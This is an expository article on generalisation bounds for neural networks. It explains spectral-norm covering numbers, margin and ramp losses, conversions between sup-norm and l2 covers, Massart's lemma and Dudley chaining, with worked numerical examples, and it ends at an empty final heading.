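# Spectral-norm covering bounds for neural networks and how they scale with sample size

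## The generalisation gap and the quantities used to bound it

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. For neural networks, one family of such bounds depends on the size of the weights, and above all on spectral norms, which measure how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) proves a central bound of this kind using a covering number, which is the number of networks needed to approximate every network whose weights obey given norm limits. The number of training examples, n, enters the argument at several points and with different powers, so the final formula is easy to misread.

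### Training loss, test loss and the gap between them

A sample consists of n pairs, each an input xᵢ and its correct label yᵢ, drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution. A loss function scores a prediction against the label. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training loss of a function f is its average loss over the sample, and its test loss is its expected loss on a fresh draw from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. Some papers, such as *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno et al., 2026), take the absolute value of this difference. The signed difference is enough here because the concern is that test loss exceeds training loss.

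Suppose someone fixes f before seeing any data. Its n losses are then independent draws of a random variable whose mean is the test loss, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded variables, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

gap ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.015, so with probability at least 99% the measured error rate is off by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

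This argument fails for a trained f because training uses the sample to choose f, so the losses of f on the sample need not be typical of its losses on new data. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (Telgarsky, 2021) gives an example of a classifier that memorises. Suppose every true label is +1 and the inputs come from a continuous distribution. A function that returns the stored label on each training input, and the value 17 everywhere else, has training error 0 and test error 1, however large n is.

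In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. They trained it once with the true labels and once with random labels, without explicit regularisation. Training accuracy was 100% both times, but test accuracy was 85.75% with true labels and 9.78% with random ones, which is chance level. The gaps between training and test accuracy were therefore about 14 and 90 percentage points, even though the architecture and training error were the same, so a useful bound has to depend on some other property of the trained network.

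The usual remedy is uniform convergence: fix a class of functions before the data arrive, and bound the gap for all of them at once. Whatever function training then picks from the class, the bound covers it. If the class has k members, one can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each with failure probability δ/k and add up the failures, which gives

gap ≤ √( ln(k/δ) / (2n) ) for every member of the class.

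With a million functions, and n and δ as before, the bound is 0.030, only twice the bound for a single function, because it depends on the number of functions k only through ln k. But a network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, so ln k must be replaced by another measure of size. Telgarsky calls the uniform approach brute force, because it may control far more functions than training would ever produce, and notes that it has been extensively criticised for deep networks.

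### Weight matrices and their norms

Bartlett and colleagues write a network with L layers as alternating matrices and nonlinearities:

F_A(x) = σ_L( A_L ⋯ σ₂( A₂ σ₁( A₁x ) ) ⋯ ).

The weight matrices A₁, …, A_L are learned in training, and the functions σ₁, …, σ_L are fixed. There are no separate bias terms. The network outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. W is the largest of the layer widths and the input dimension.

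Each σᵢ must be Lipschitz with some constant ρᵢ, meaning that the distance between two outputs is at most ρᵢ times the distance between the inputs. The ReLU, which replaces every negative coordinate by zero, has constant 1. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group of coordinates, also has constant 1 if the groups do not overlap. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, tabulate the constants of other common choices: 1 for tanh, about 1.13 for the GELU, and 1/4 for the sigmoid, for which earlier papers had given 1. The 2017 theorem also requires σᵢ(0) = 0, which rules out the sigmoid because its value at zero is 1/2.

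The bounds use three ways of measuring a matrix. Take the matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5).

| Norm | Definition | A | Transpose of A | m × m identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral, ‖A‖_σ | largest singular value | √45 ≈ 6.71 | 6.71 | 1 |
| Frobenius, ‖A‖_F | square root of the sum of squared entries | √50 ≈ 7.07 | 7.07 | √m |
| (2,1), ‖A‖₂,₁ | sum of the Euclidean norms of the columns | 5 + 5 = 10 | 3 + √41 ≈ 9.40 | m |

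The spectral norm of A is its largest singular value, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. Here AᵀA has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and eigenvalues 45 and 5, so the spectral norm is √45. A stretches the unit vector (1, 1)/√2 the most, sending it to (3, 9)/√2, which has length √45. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √(9 + 16 + 25) = √50. Of the three norms, only the (2,1) norm can change when A is transposed. Bartlett and colleagues apply it to the transposed weight matrix, so it sums the lengths of the neurons' incoming weight vectors.

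The spectral, Frobenius and (2,1) norms of a 2 × 2 matrix are close together, but those of a wide layer can be far apart. For example, the identity matrix of size 1,000 has spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm about 31.6 and (2,1) norm 1,000. Bounds that look alike can therefore differ by large factors depending on which norm they use. The notation can also be confusing, since ‖A‖₂ means the Frobenius norm in the 2017 paper and the spectral norm in the survey by Luo and colleagues.

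### The product of spectral norms

Feed two inputs x and x′ through the network. After the first matrix their distance is at most ‖A₁‖_σ ‖x − x′‖, because the spectral norm is the greatest possible stretch. The nonlinearity σ₁ multiplies that by ρ₁ at most. Repeating the step through all L layers gives

‖F_A(x) − F_A(x′)‖ ≤ ( ρ₁‖A₁‖_σ · ρ₂‖A₂‖_σ ⋯ ρ_L‖A_L‖_σ ) ‖x − x′‖.

The product in brackets is thus an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Each σᵢ maps zero to zero, so the network does too. Setting x′ = 0 therefore shows that an input of Euclidean norm at most B produces an output of norm at most B times the product.

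The product of the layers' spectral norms is sensitive to depth. It is 2.6 for ten ReLU layers of norm 1.1 and 1,024 for ten layers of norm 2. It can badly overstate the true Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the largest stretch of each layer even when one layer's output does not lie in the direction the next layer stretches most. Let A₁ keep only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional input and let A₂ keep only the second. Both matrices have spectral norm 1, so the product of their norms is 1, yet with a ReLU between them the network outputs zero for every input. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, as Luo and colleagues recount. A single layer's spectral norm takes little computation to estimate, by repeated multiplication with the matrix and its transpose, and this is a large part of the product's appeal.

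### Margin and ramp loss

The margin of a network on a labelled example is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If the scores are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.2, the margin is 0.8 when the first class is correct and −1.5 when the second is. A positive margin means the network classifies the example correctly, and a larger positive margin means the scores would have to change more before the prediction changed.

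The size of a margin means little by itself. Multiplying the last weight matrix of a ReLU network by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. The product of spectral norms also grows tenfold, so the ratio of product to margin stays the same, and a bound that depends on this ratio does not improve when the network's scores are simply scaled up.

The 0-1 loss depends only on the sign of the margin, not its size. It jumps from 0 to 1 as the margin crosses zero, so two networks with almost identical scores can have different losses on the same example. The ramp loss removes the jump. For γ > 0, it equals 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when the margin is at least γ, and 1 − margin/γ in between. With γ = 1, the margin of 0.8 above gives a loss of 0.2.

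The ramp loss is a good substitute for the 0-1 loss for two reasons. First, it changes gradually with the scores. The ramp has slope 1/γ, and Bartlett and colleagues show that the margin changes by at most twice the distance between two score vectors, so a change of size t in the scores changes the loss by at most 2t/γ. At γ = 1, if two networks' score vectors on an example are 0.05 apart, their losses differ by at most 0.1. Second, the ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so any upper bound on the expected ramp loss is also an upper bound on the test error, which is the probability of a wrong answer.

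### Rademacher complexity and the margin bound

Rademacher complexity supplies the measure of size that an infinite class needs. Let ε₁, …, εₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. For a class H of functions h on labelled examples,

Rad(H) = (1/n) · E[ largest value of ε₁h(x₁, y₁) + ⋯ + εₙh(xₙ, yₙ) over all h in H ],

where the expectation runs over the signs and the sample stays fixed. The complexity is high if, for most patterns of signs, some function in the class matches the pattern. Telgarsky works mainly with the sum before division by n. The factor 1/n belongs to the definition here, and overlooking it is one way to get a wrong rate.

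A class with a single function has Rademacher complexity 0, since the random signs average out. A class containing only the constant functions +1 and −1 has complexity of order 1/√n. If the functions take values ±1 and can realise every pattern on the sample, the complexity is 1, its maximum. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their random-label experiments that standard networks with unrestricted weights must have complexity close to 1.

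Random signs enter the theory through a symmetry argument, which Telgarsky sets out in full. The argument uses a second sample of n examples from the same distribution. The expected worst gap over the class is at most the expected worst difference between the two samples' average losses. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged but flips the sign of the i-th difference, so inserting random signs does not change the expectation. Splitting the result into one part per sample shows that the expected worst gap is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity. Sonoda and colleagues have verified this inequality in the proof checker Lean, for a variant of Rademacher complexity defined with absolute values.

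Lemma 3.1 of the 2017 paper combines these pieces. Fix a class F of networks and a margin γ, and let F_γ be the class of ramp losses that those networks produce. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every f in F satisfies

Pr[ f gives the wrong class ] ≤ (training ramp loss of f) + 2 Rad(F_γ) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The printed lemma has ln(1/δ) in the last term, but its proof gives ln(2/δ), as do Telgarsky's notes and the survey by Luo and colleagues. The difference is negligible in practice.

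One can compute the training ramp loss after training. It is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ, and it is positive if any example has margin below γ, even when the network classifies the whole sample correctly.

The complexity term depends on the class and the sample, and it is the same for every network in the class. A larger γ makes the ramp flatter and tends to lower this term, but it also raises the training ramp loss. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that computing the term exactly is infeasible for current models because it requires maximising over all networks in the class. Ramp losses lie between 0 and 1, so the complexity of F_γ can reach 1/2. At that value the doubled term equals 1 and the inequality holds trivially.

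The confidence term, 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample. The worst gap can exceed its expectation, and the complexity measured on the sample can fall below its own expectation. The second deviation counts double, which gives the factor 3. Each event gets half of the allowed failure probability, which turns 1/δ into 2/δ. The term does not depend on the network. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01 it is about 0.049, and quadrupling n halves it.

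The bound therefore depends on the neural network class only through Rad(F_γ), and the random-label experiments show that this term is too large to be useful unless the class is restricted. Bartlett and colleagues restrict it by capping, for each layer, the spectral norm of the weight matrix and the (2,1) norm of its transpose. The question is then how large this restricted class is, measured only by its outputs on n inputs, and how that size changes as n grows.

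## Covering numbers and the square root of n

An infinite class has no finite size k to use in ln k, but a finite set of functions may still come close to every member of the class. Given a distance between functions and a radius ε > 0, a finite set V is an ε-cover of a class F if every f in F lies within distance ε of some member of V. The covering number N(F, ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover, and the metric entropy is its logarithm, ln N(F, ε). Kakade calls the metric entropy the ε-entropy in the lecture notes *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*.

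The constant functions with values between 0 and 1 are a simple example. At radius 0.1, the five constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a cover. Four constants are too few, because each covers an interval of length 0.2 and together they cover at most 0.8. The covering number is therefore 5, and the entropy is ln 5 ≈ 1.6. At radius 0.01, the covering number is 50 and the entropy is 3.9.

### Four distances

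A covering number is defined relative to a distance, and work on neural networks uses four. For two functions f and g and a sample of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, let rᵢ be the difference between f and g at xᵢ. For functions with one output this is |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|, and for networks it is the Euclidean distance between the two score vectors.

| Distance | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sup-norm over the domain | largest difference between f and g at any allowed input |
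| Sup-norm over the sample | largest of r₁, …, rₙ |
| Normalised l2 | √( (r₁² + ⋯ + rₙ²)/n ) |
| Unnormalised l2 | √( r₁² + ⋯ + rₙ² ) |

The two l2 distances are often hard to tell apart from the notation. Bartlett and colleagues stack a network's outputs on all n inputs into one matrix and take its Frobenius norm, which gives the unnormalised distance. Sonoda and colleagues divide by n under the square root, as do Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, and Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*. Bartlett and colleagues and Alon and colleagues both write ‖·‖₂, but with n = 10,000 the unnormalised distance is 100 times the normalised one.

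The following table shows how the distances respond to three patterns of error over 10,000 sample points.

| Difference between f and g | Sup-norm over the sample | Normalised l2 | Unnormalised l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 at every point | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 at 100 points, 0 elsewhere | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 at one point, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

A small error everywhere and a large error at one point can have the same size in either l2 distance. The sup-norm is larger in the second case, so a sup-norm cover is a stricter requirement.

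### Converting a sup-norm cover into an l2 cover

Suppose f and g differ by at most ε at each of the n points. Then

r₁² + ⋯ + rₙ² ≤ nε², and so √( r₁² + ⋯ + rₙ² ) ≤ √n · ε.

A set that covers F to within ε/√n in sup-norm over the sample therefore covers it to within ε in unnormalised l2 distance:

N(F, ε, unnormalised l2) ≤ N(F, ε/√n, sup-norm over the sample).

The √n appears because the unnormalised distance adds n squared errors. The normalised distance averages them. If every rᵢ is at most ε, the average of the squares is at most ε², and its root is at most ε. Hence

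N(F, ε, normalised l2) ≤ N(F, ε, sup-norm over the sample),

with the same radius on both sides and no √n.

The first row of the table above is the case n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01. A sup-norm cover of radius 0.01 is also a normalised l2 cover of radius 0.01 and an unnormalised l2 cover of radius 1. A radius of 1 is small here because two loss functions with values between 0 and 1 can be as much as √n = 100 apart in unnormalised l2 distance.

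A formula that takes a covering number as input has to use the same convention for the radius as the covering number. The entropy integral, which bounds Rademacher complexity in terms of entropy, has a factor of 12/√n in front when the radii are normalised, as Kakade shows in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, and 12/n when they are not. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) uses the normalised form, so the radii of its sup-norm covers go into the integral without conversion.

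The inequalities in the other direction are less favourable. The largest rᵢ² is one of the terms in the sum, so

max rᵢ ≤ (unnormalised l2 distance) = √n · (normalised l2 distance).

An unnormalised l2 cover is therefore also a sup-norm cover over the sample at the same radius. A normalised l2 cover needs radius ε/√n to guarantee a sup-norm error of at most ε. The last row of the table shows that a larger radius is not enough in general, because when one of 10,000 entries is 1 and the rest are 0, the largest error is √n = 100 times the normalised distance.

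### What the change of radius costs

Replacing the radius ε by ε/√n can increase the entropy slightly or greatly, depending on how fast the entropy grows as the radius shrinks. Most bounds for neural networks take one of two forms.

One form the entropy can take is D·ln(1/ε), up to constants inside the logarithm, where D is a number of parameters. To derive it, we choose points in a D-dimensional ball of radius R, each more than ε away from all earlier ones, until no more fit. Every point of the ball is then within ε of a chosen point, so the chosen points form an ε-cover. The balls of radius ε/2 around them do not overlap and all lie inside a ball of radius R + ε/2, so comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 2R/ε)^D of them. The entropy is therefore at most D·ln(1 + 2R/ε).

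Changing the radius to ε/√n turns D·ln(1/ε) into

D·ln(√n/ε) = D·ln(1/ε) + (D/2)·ln n.

With n = 10,000 the extra term is 4.6 D.

The other shape is C²/ε², where C depends on norms of the weights and inputs and, at most logarithmically, on the number of parameters. The same change of radius gives

C²/(ε/√n)² = n · C²/ε²,

so the conversion multiplies the entropy by n. More generally, an entropy of order (1/ε)^p grows by a factor of n^(p/2). Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani compare five entropy bounds for sigmoid networks. Three depend on ε only through a logarithm and the spectral bound grows as 1/ε², while an older norm-based bound grows as (1/ε)^(2L) for L layers. For that last shape the factor would be n^L.

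| Entropy in sup-norm | In unnormalised l2 at radius ε | At n = 10,000 and ε = 1 | Same, if one forgets the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D·ln(1/ε) | D·ln(1/ε) + (D/2)·ln n | 4.6 D | 0 |
| C²/ε² | nC²/ε² | 10,000 C² | C² |

*On Computation and Generalization of GANs with Spectrum Control* (2018) bounds the generalisation error of generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates samples and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real data. The paper covers the discriminators in sup-norm, with D = W²L, but uses the covering number at radius ε in the unnormalised entropy integral, where the radius should be ε/√n. The resulting bound is proportional to √( W²L · ln(√(Wn)·Lβ) / n ), where β is B times the product of the spectral-norm limits. Correcting the radius replaces √(Wn) inside the logarithm with √W·n. For W = 100, L = 5, β = 1 and n = 10,000, this raises the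 logarithm from 8.5 to 13.1 and the bound by about 24%. The rate in n stays the same up to logarithms.

With the C²/ε² shape, the same slip would make the entropy n times too small. Generalisation bounds depend on the square root of the entropy, so the final bound would be too small by a factor of √n, and a rate of 1/√n would look like 1/n. Converting twice would instead make the bound too large by a factor of √n, so it would not shrink as the sample grows.

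The network cover of Bartlett and colleagues has this second shape and needs no conversion, because they state it in unnormalised l2 distance from the start. Their entropy bound is ‖X‖_F² · K/ε², where X is the data matrix and K collects the factors that depend on the weight norms and, logarithmically, on W. The factor n is present but sits inside the data norm, since ‖X‖_F² ≤ nB². At normalised radius τ, which is unnormalised radius √n·τ, the bound becomes

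‖X‖_F² · K/(nτ²) ≤ B²K/τ²,

and n disappears. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani list the same spectral bound for the normalised distance, and the formula looks identical to the original because they also divide the Frobenius norm of X by √n.

### Covering the sample or the whole domain

Three of the four distances depend only on the functions' values on the sample. A cover in one of these distances is called an empirical cover, and it may change with the sample. The uniform covering number removes this dependence by taking the largest empirical covering number over all samples of size n. A sup-norm cover over the whole domain is also a sup-norm cover on every sample, so the smallest sup-norm cover on any sample is no larger.

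A domain-wide cover also has a more direct use. Suppose N functions cover the losses of a class to within α at every possible example. Moving from any loss function in the class to its nearest cover member changes the training loss by at most α and the test loss by at most α. Applying the bound for finite classes to the cover members then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ 2α + √( ln(N/δ) / (2n) ) for every member of the class.

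Kakade opens his notes with an argument of this kind. It fails for an empirical cover, because closeness on the sample does not imply closeness on new inputs. Telgarsky's memorising classifier is at distance 0 from the constant function +1 in all three sample distances, but it has test error 1 while the constant has test error 0. Empirical covers instead bound Rademacher complexity, which depends only on the functions' values on the sample.

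A cover over the whole domain can be larger than one over the sample, and in some cases no finite cover exists. For example, let f_t(x) be the threshold function on the real line that is 1 for x ≤ t and 0 otherwise. Any two of these functions differ by 1 somewhere, so no finite set covers them all in sup-norm over the domain at a radius below 1/2. On n distinct sample points they produce only n + 1 different patterns, and a sup-norm cover over the sample at such a radius needs all of them. In normalised l2 distance, patterns that differ at k points are √(k/n) apart. At radius 0.1 and n = 10,000, one pattern therefore covers every pattern that differs from it at 100 points or fewer, and 50 patterns cover the class. With a million points, the sup-norm cover needs 1,000,001 patterns, while 50 still suffice in normalised l2 distance.

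Alon and colleagues prove that general real-valued classes have normalised l2 covering bounds that do not depend on n. Their bound uses the class's fat-shattering dimension v at scale γ. This is the largest number of points, each with its own threshold, at which functions in the class can realise every pattern of "at least γ/2 above" and "at least γ/2 below". For functions with values in [−1, 1], the entropy at normalised l2 radius γ/2 + ε is at most a constant times v·ln³(e/ε). The comparable sup-norm bound, from earlier work, is of order v·ln(1/ε)·ln²(en), and Alon and colleagues note that some dependence on n is unavoidable in the sup norm. That bound depends on n only logarithmically, whereas converting between distances can introduce a factor of n.

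### Covers inside and outside the class

Definitions also differ on whether the members of a cover must belong to the class. Bartlett and colleagues, Sonoda and colleagues, and Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani require it, which makes the cover internal, or proper. Alon and colleagues allow any vectors of values, which makes it external. Szepesvári and Chandak (2023), in *Packing and Covering Numbers*, call an internal cover an "inside cover". According to the lecture notes *maximal inequalities*, some authors use the plain term "ε-cover" for the external kind.

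The choice changes the radius by at most a factor of 2:

N_external(ε) ≤ N_internal(ε) ≤ N_external(ε/2).

The left inequality holds because every internal cover is also an external one. For the right inequality, take an external cover of radius ε/2 and replace each of its members with a function from the class within ε/2 of it, dropping any member that has no such function. By the triangle inequality, every function in the class is then within ε of one of the replacements. A class with two members, the constants 0 and 1, shows that the factor of 2 can be necessary. The constant 1/2 covers both at radius 1/2, but covering both with a single member of the class requires radius 1.

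Halving the radius adds D·ln 2 to an entropy of the form D·ln(1/ε) and multiplies one of the form C²/ε² by 4. Neither change depends on n, so halving affects constants but not rates. The factor of 2 matters to Alon and colleagues, who want the smallest achievable error at a given scale and therefore build their covers directly to avoid it.

### Zhang's sup-norm cover of linear functions

A bound of the form C²/ε² in normalised l2 distance seems to make sup-norm covers hopeless, since the only general route from one to the other multiplies the entropy by n. Linear functions escape this penalty. Consider the functions x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩, where w has Euclidean norm at most a and the inputs have d coordinates and norm at most B. The matrix cover of Bartlett and colleagues, restricted to a single output and rescaled to normalised l2 distance, gives

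ln N ≤ ⌈a²B²/ε²⌉ · ln(2d).

Bartlett and colleagues took the idea from an earlier paper on linear predictors. Zhang (2002), in *Covering Number Bounds of Certain Regularized Linear Function Classes*, also bounded the covering number in sup-norm over the sample:

ln N ≤ 36 · (a²B²/ε²) · ln( 2⌈4aB/ε + 2⌉·n + 1 ).

Compared with the l2 bound, Zhang's bound has an extra constant of 36, and its logarithm contains n instead of d. It has no factor of n outside the logarithm.

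The method behind this comes from online learning, where an algorithm corrects its predictor one mistake at a time. A simplified version for Euclidean norms fits in a paragraph. Fix a target vector w* of norm at most a, and start from w = 0. Whenever some sample point xᵢ has a prediction error |⟨w − w*, xᵢ⟩| larger than ε, add or subtract (ε/B²)·xᵢ, whichever reduces the error. Expanding the square shows that each correction lowers ‖w − w*‖² by more than ε²/B². This quantity starts at no more than a², so there can be at most a²B²/ε² corrections. When they stop, w predicts within ε of w* at every sample point. The final w depends only on which points the algorithm used and with which signs. That leaves 2n options per correction, plus the option of having stopped, so at most (2n + 1)^(a²B²/ε²) different vectors can result. They form a sup-norm cover with

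ln N ≤ (a²B²/ε²) · ln(2n + 1).

The cover is external, because a corrected w can have norm greater than a. Its constant is better than the one in Zhang's theorem, which also handles other pairs of norms.

Take a = B = 1, ε = 0.2 and n = d = 10,000, so that a²B²/ε² = 25.

| Cover of the linear class | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Normalised l2 | at most 248 |
| Sup-norm over the sample, by shrinking the l2 radius to ε/√n | at most 2.5 million |
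| Sup-norm over the sample, Zhang's theorem | at most 11,700 |
| Sup-norm over the sample, by the correction argument above | at most 248 |
| Sup-norm over the domain | at least 16,000 |

The last row comes from comparing volumes. Over inputs with norm at most B, the largest difference between two linear functions with weight vectors w and w′ is B‖w − w′‖, so a domain-wide cover must cover the d-dimensional ball of weight vectors. This takes at least (aB/ε)^d members, so the entropy is at least 10,000 · ln 5. Requiring the cover to be accurate only at the 10,000 sample points replaces the linear dependence on d with a logarithmic dependence on n.

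Sup-norm covers are still used for networks because they suit classification losses. The ramp loss changes by at most 2/γ times the largest change in any class score, so a cover that is accurate for every class score at every sample point controls the loss directly, and the number of classes enters only through a logarithm. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, give this as their reason for working in the sup-norm, and credit Zhang with the norm-based covers that Bartlett and colleagues apply to each layer. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, derive covers of single layers in both sup-norm and l2 distance.

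## From a covering number to a generalisation bound

On a fixed sample x₁, …, xₙ, each function f in a class gives a vector v = (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)). The Rademacher complexity of the class is the expected largest value of (s₁v₁ + ⋯ + sₙvₙ)/n over these vectors, where s₁, …, sₙ are the random signs, written as s because ε now stands for a radius. Norms and distances in this section are normalised l2 unless stated otherwise. Losses between 0 and 1 give vectors of norm at most 1, and the vector of signs has norm exactly 1.

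### Massart's lemma

Suppose the set contains only M vectors, each of norm at most r. Then

Rad ≤ r · √( 2 ln M / n ).

Textbooks call this Massart's lemma. To prove it, let Z be the largest of the M signed sums s₁v₁ + ⋯ + sₙvₙ. For any t > 0, Jensen's inequality gives exp(t·E[Z]) ≤ E[exp(tZ)], and exp(tZ) is at most the sum of the M separate exponentials. Because the signs are independent, the expectation of each exponential is a product of the factors (exp(tvᵢ) + exp(−tvᵢ))/2, and each factor is at most exp(t²vᵢ²/2). The squares vᵢ² add up to at most nr², so

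exp(t·E[Z]) ≤ M · exp(t²nr²/2), which means E[Z] ≤ (ln M)/t + tnr²/2.

The best t makes the two terms equal and gives E[Z] ≤ r√(2n ln M). Dividing by n gives the lemma.

Like the bound for finite classes, this bound depends on the logarithm of the number of vectors, but it is also proportional to r. With n = 10,000, the complexity of a million vectors is at most 0.053 if they have norm 1 and at most 0.0053 if they have norm 0.1.

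### One cover is not enough

For an infinite class, take an internal cover of radius τ with N(τ) members, and let v̂ be the member nearest to v. Split v into v̂ and the remainder v − v̂. Massart's lemma handles the finitely many v̂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the signed average of the remainder is at most the norm of the sign vector times the norm of v − v̂, which is at most τ. Hence

Rad ≤ τ + r · √( 2 ln N(τ) / n ).

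Telgarsky proves this one-scale bound in unnormalised form. A small τ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. With entropy C²/τ² and r = 1, the sum is τ + √2·C/(τ√n), and the best choice, τ = (2C²/n)^(1/4), gives

Rad ≤ 2 · (2C²/n)^(1/4) ≈ 2.4 · √C / n^(1/4).

Halving this bound takes 16 times as many examples, whereas halving a bound of order 1/√n takes four times as many.

The argument gives a loose bound because it treats the members of a fine cover as unrelated vectors of norm r. Many of them lie close together, so their signed sums are nearly equal, and the argument overstates how large the largest sum can be.

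### Chaining

Chaining replaces the single cover with a sequence of covers whose radii halve at each step. Let u_j = 2^(−j), so the radii are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. For each j ≥ 1, take a smallest cover of radius u_j and let v_j be its member nearest to v. Start the chain at v₀ = 0, which lies within distance 1 of every vector in the set. Then, for any number of steps J,

v = v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + ⋯ + (v_J − v_{J−1}) + (v − v_J).

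The largest signed average of a sum is at most the sum of the largest signed averages of its parts, so we can bound each part separately.

1. The starting point v₀ is zero and contributes nothing.
2. Both v_j and v_{j−1} are close to v, at distances of at most u_j and 2u_j. Their difference therefore has norm at most 3u_j. Each difference comes from a pair of cover members, so there are at most N(u_j)·N(u_{j−1}) ≤ N(u_j)² of them. Massart's lemma bounds their contribution by 3u_j·√(4 ln N(u_j)/n) = 6u_j·√(ln N(u_j)/n).
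3. The remainder v − v_J contributes at most u_J, by Cauchy–Schwarz as before.

Adding up gives

Rad ≤ u_J + (6/√n) · [ u₁√(ln N(u₁)) + u₂√(ln N(u₂)) + ⋯ + u_J√(ln N(u_J)) ].

Fine covers still have many members, but each now enters with a norm in proportion to its radius.

The sum is easier to evaluate as an integral. Since u_j is twice the gap between u_j and u_{j+1}, and the entropy grows as the radius shrinks, each term u_j√(ln N(u_j)) is at most twice the integral of √(ln N(u)) from u_{j+1} to u_j. The factor 6 becomes 12. For a chosen cut-off τ, stop the chain at the J for which u_{J+1} ≥ τ > u_{J+2}. The remainder is then at most u_J = 4u_{J+2} < 4τ, and for every τ between 0 and 1/2

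Rad ≤ 4τ + (12/√n) · ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u running from τ to 1/2.

This is Dudley's entropy integral bound. Dudley introduced entropy integrals in 1967 to study Gaussian processes, and later authors adapted the method to random signs.

### The same bound in unnormalised distance

Bartlett and colleagues state the bound for unnormalised l2 distance. Their Lemma A.5 reads, for functions with values in [0, 1] and any α > 0,

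Rad ≤ 4α/√n + (12/n) · ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε, with ε running from α to √n.

The substitution ε = √n·u shows that the two statements agree, except that the 2017 version has an upper limit of 1 instead of 1/2, which makes it slightly looser. An unnormalised cover of radius √n·u is a normalised cover of radius u, and dε = √n·du, so the prefactor 12/n becomes 12/√n and the limits become α/√n and 1. With τ = α/√n, the first term becomes 4τ.

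Bartlett and colleagues also assume that the zero function belongs to the class. A class of ramp losses may not contain it, but adding it does not lower the complexity and enlarges each cover by at most one member. In *Mathematical Statistics*, Rakhlin (2024) uses 8 in place of 4 and integrates up to half the diameter of the class.

### Evaluating the integral

If the entropy is D·ln(1/u), as for a class with D parameters, the integral converges even with τ = 0. The integral of √(ln(1/u)) from 0 to 1 is √π/2 ≈ 0.89, so

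Rad ≤ 10.7 · √(D/n).

A constant c > 1 inside the logarithm adds at most √(ln c) to the 0.89. The one-scale bound gives order √(D·ln n/n) for the same class, so chaining removes a factor of √(ln n). Alon and colleagues recount how chaining helped settle an old question about functions with only two values. The size of a class of such functions is measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's original argument required order d·ln(1/ε)/ε² examples to reach accuracy ε. Chaining, together with sharper covering numbers by Haussler and concentration bounds by Talagrand, reduced this to order d/ε², which is optimal in the worst case.

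If the entropy is C²/u², the integral of C/u from τ to 1/2 is C·ln(1/(2τ)). It grows without limit as τ goes to 0, so the cut-off is necessary:

Rad ≤ 4τ + (12C/√n) · ln(1/(2τ)).

The bound is smallest at τ = 3C/√n, where it equals (12C/√n)·(1 + ln(√n/(6C))). Up to constants this is C·ln n/√n, which shrinks much faster than n^(−1/4). In unnormalised distance the entropy is R/ε² with R = nC², and the best cut-off is α = 3√(R/n), as Bartlett and colleagues note. They use the simpler α = 1/n, which turns the logarithm into ln(n^1.5). For C = 1 and n = 10,000, this makes the bound about three times larger, 1.66 instead of 0.54.

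The chaining sum shows where the logarithm comes from. With entropy (C/u)^p, the term for radius u_j is proportional to u_j^(1−p/2). When p < 2, the terms shrink geometrically as the radius halves, the coarse covers dominate, and the total is of order 1/√n. When p > 2, the terms grow and the finest cover dominates. At p = 2, every radius contributes the same amount, 6C/√n, and the number of halvings needed to get from radius 1 down to order C/√n is about log₂(√n/C). Entropy C²/u² is therefore the borderline case, and the factor ln n counts the scales. Rakhlin compares the rates that the two methods give:

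| Entropy at radius u | One-scale bound | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| D·ln(1/u) | √(D·ln n/n) | √(D/n) |
| 1/u | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1/u² | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2)·ln n |
| 1/u⁴ | n^(−1/6) | n^(−1/4) |

When the entropy grows as (1/u)^p with p > 2, chaining gives a rate of n^(−1/p). In the older norm-based covering bound for sigmoid networks, the entropy grows as (1/u)^(2L), so the rate is only n^(−1/(2L)) for L ≥ 2 layers. With five layers, reducing the bound tenfold would take 10¹⁰ times as much data.

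### The resulting bound, with its constants

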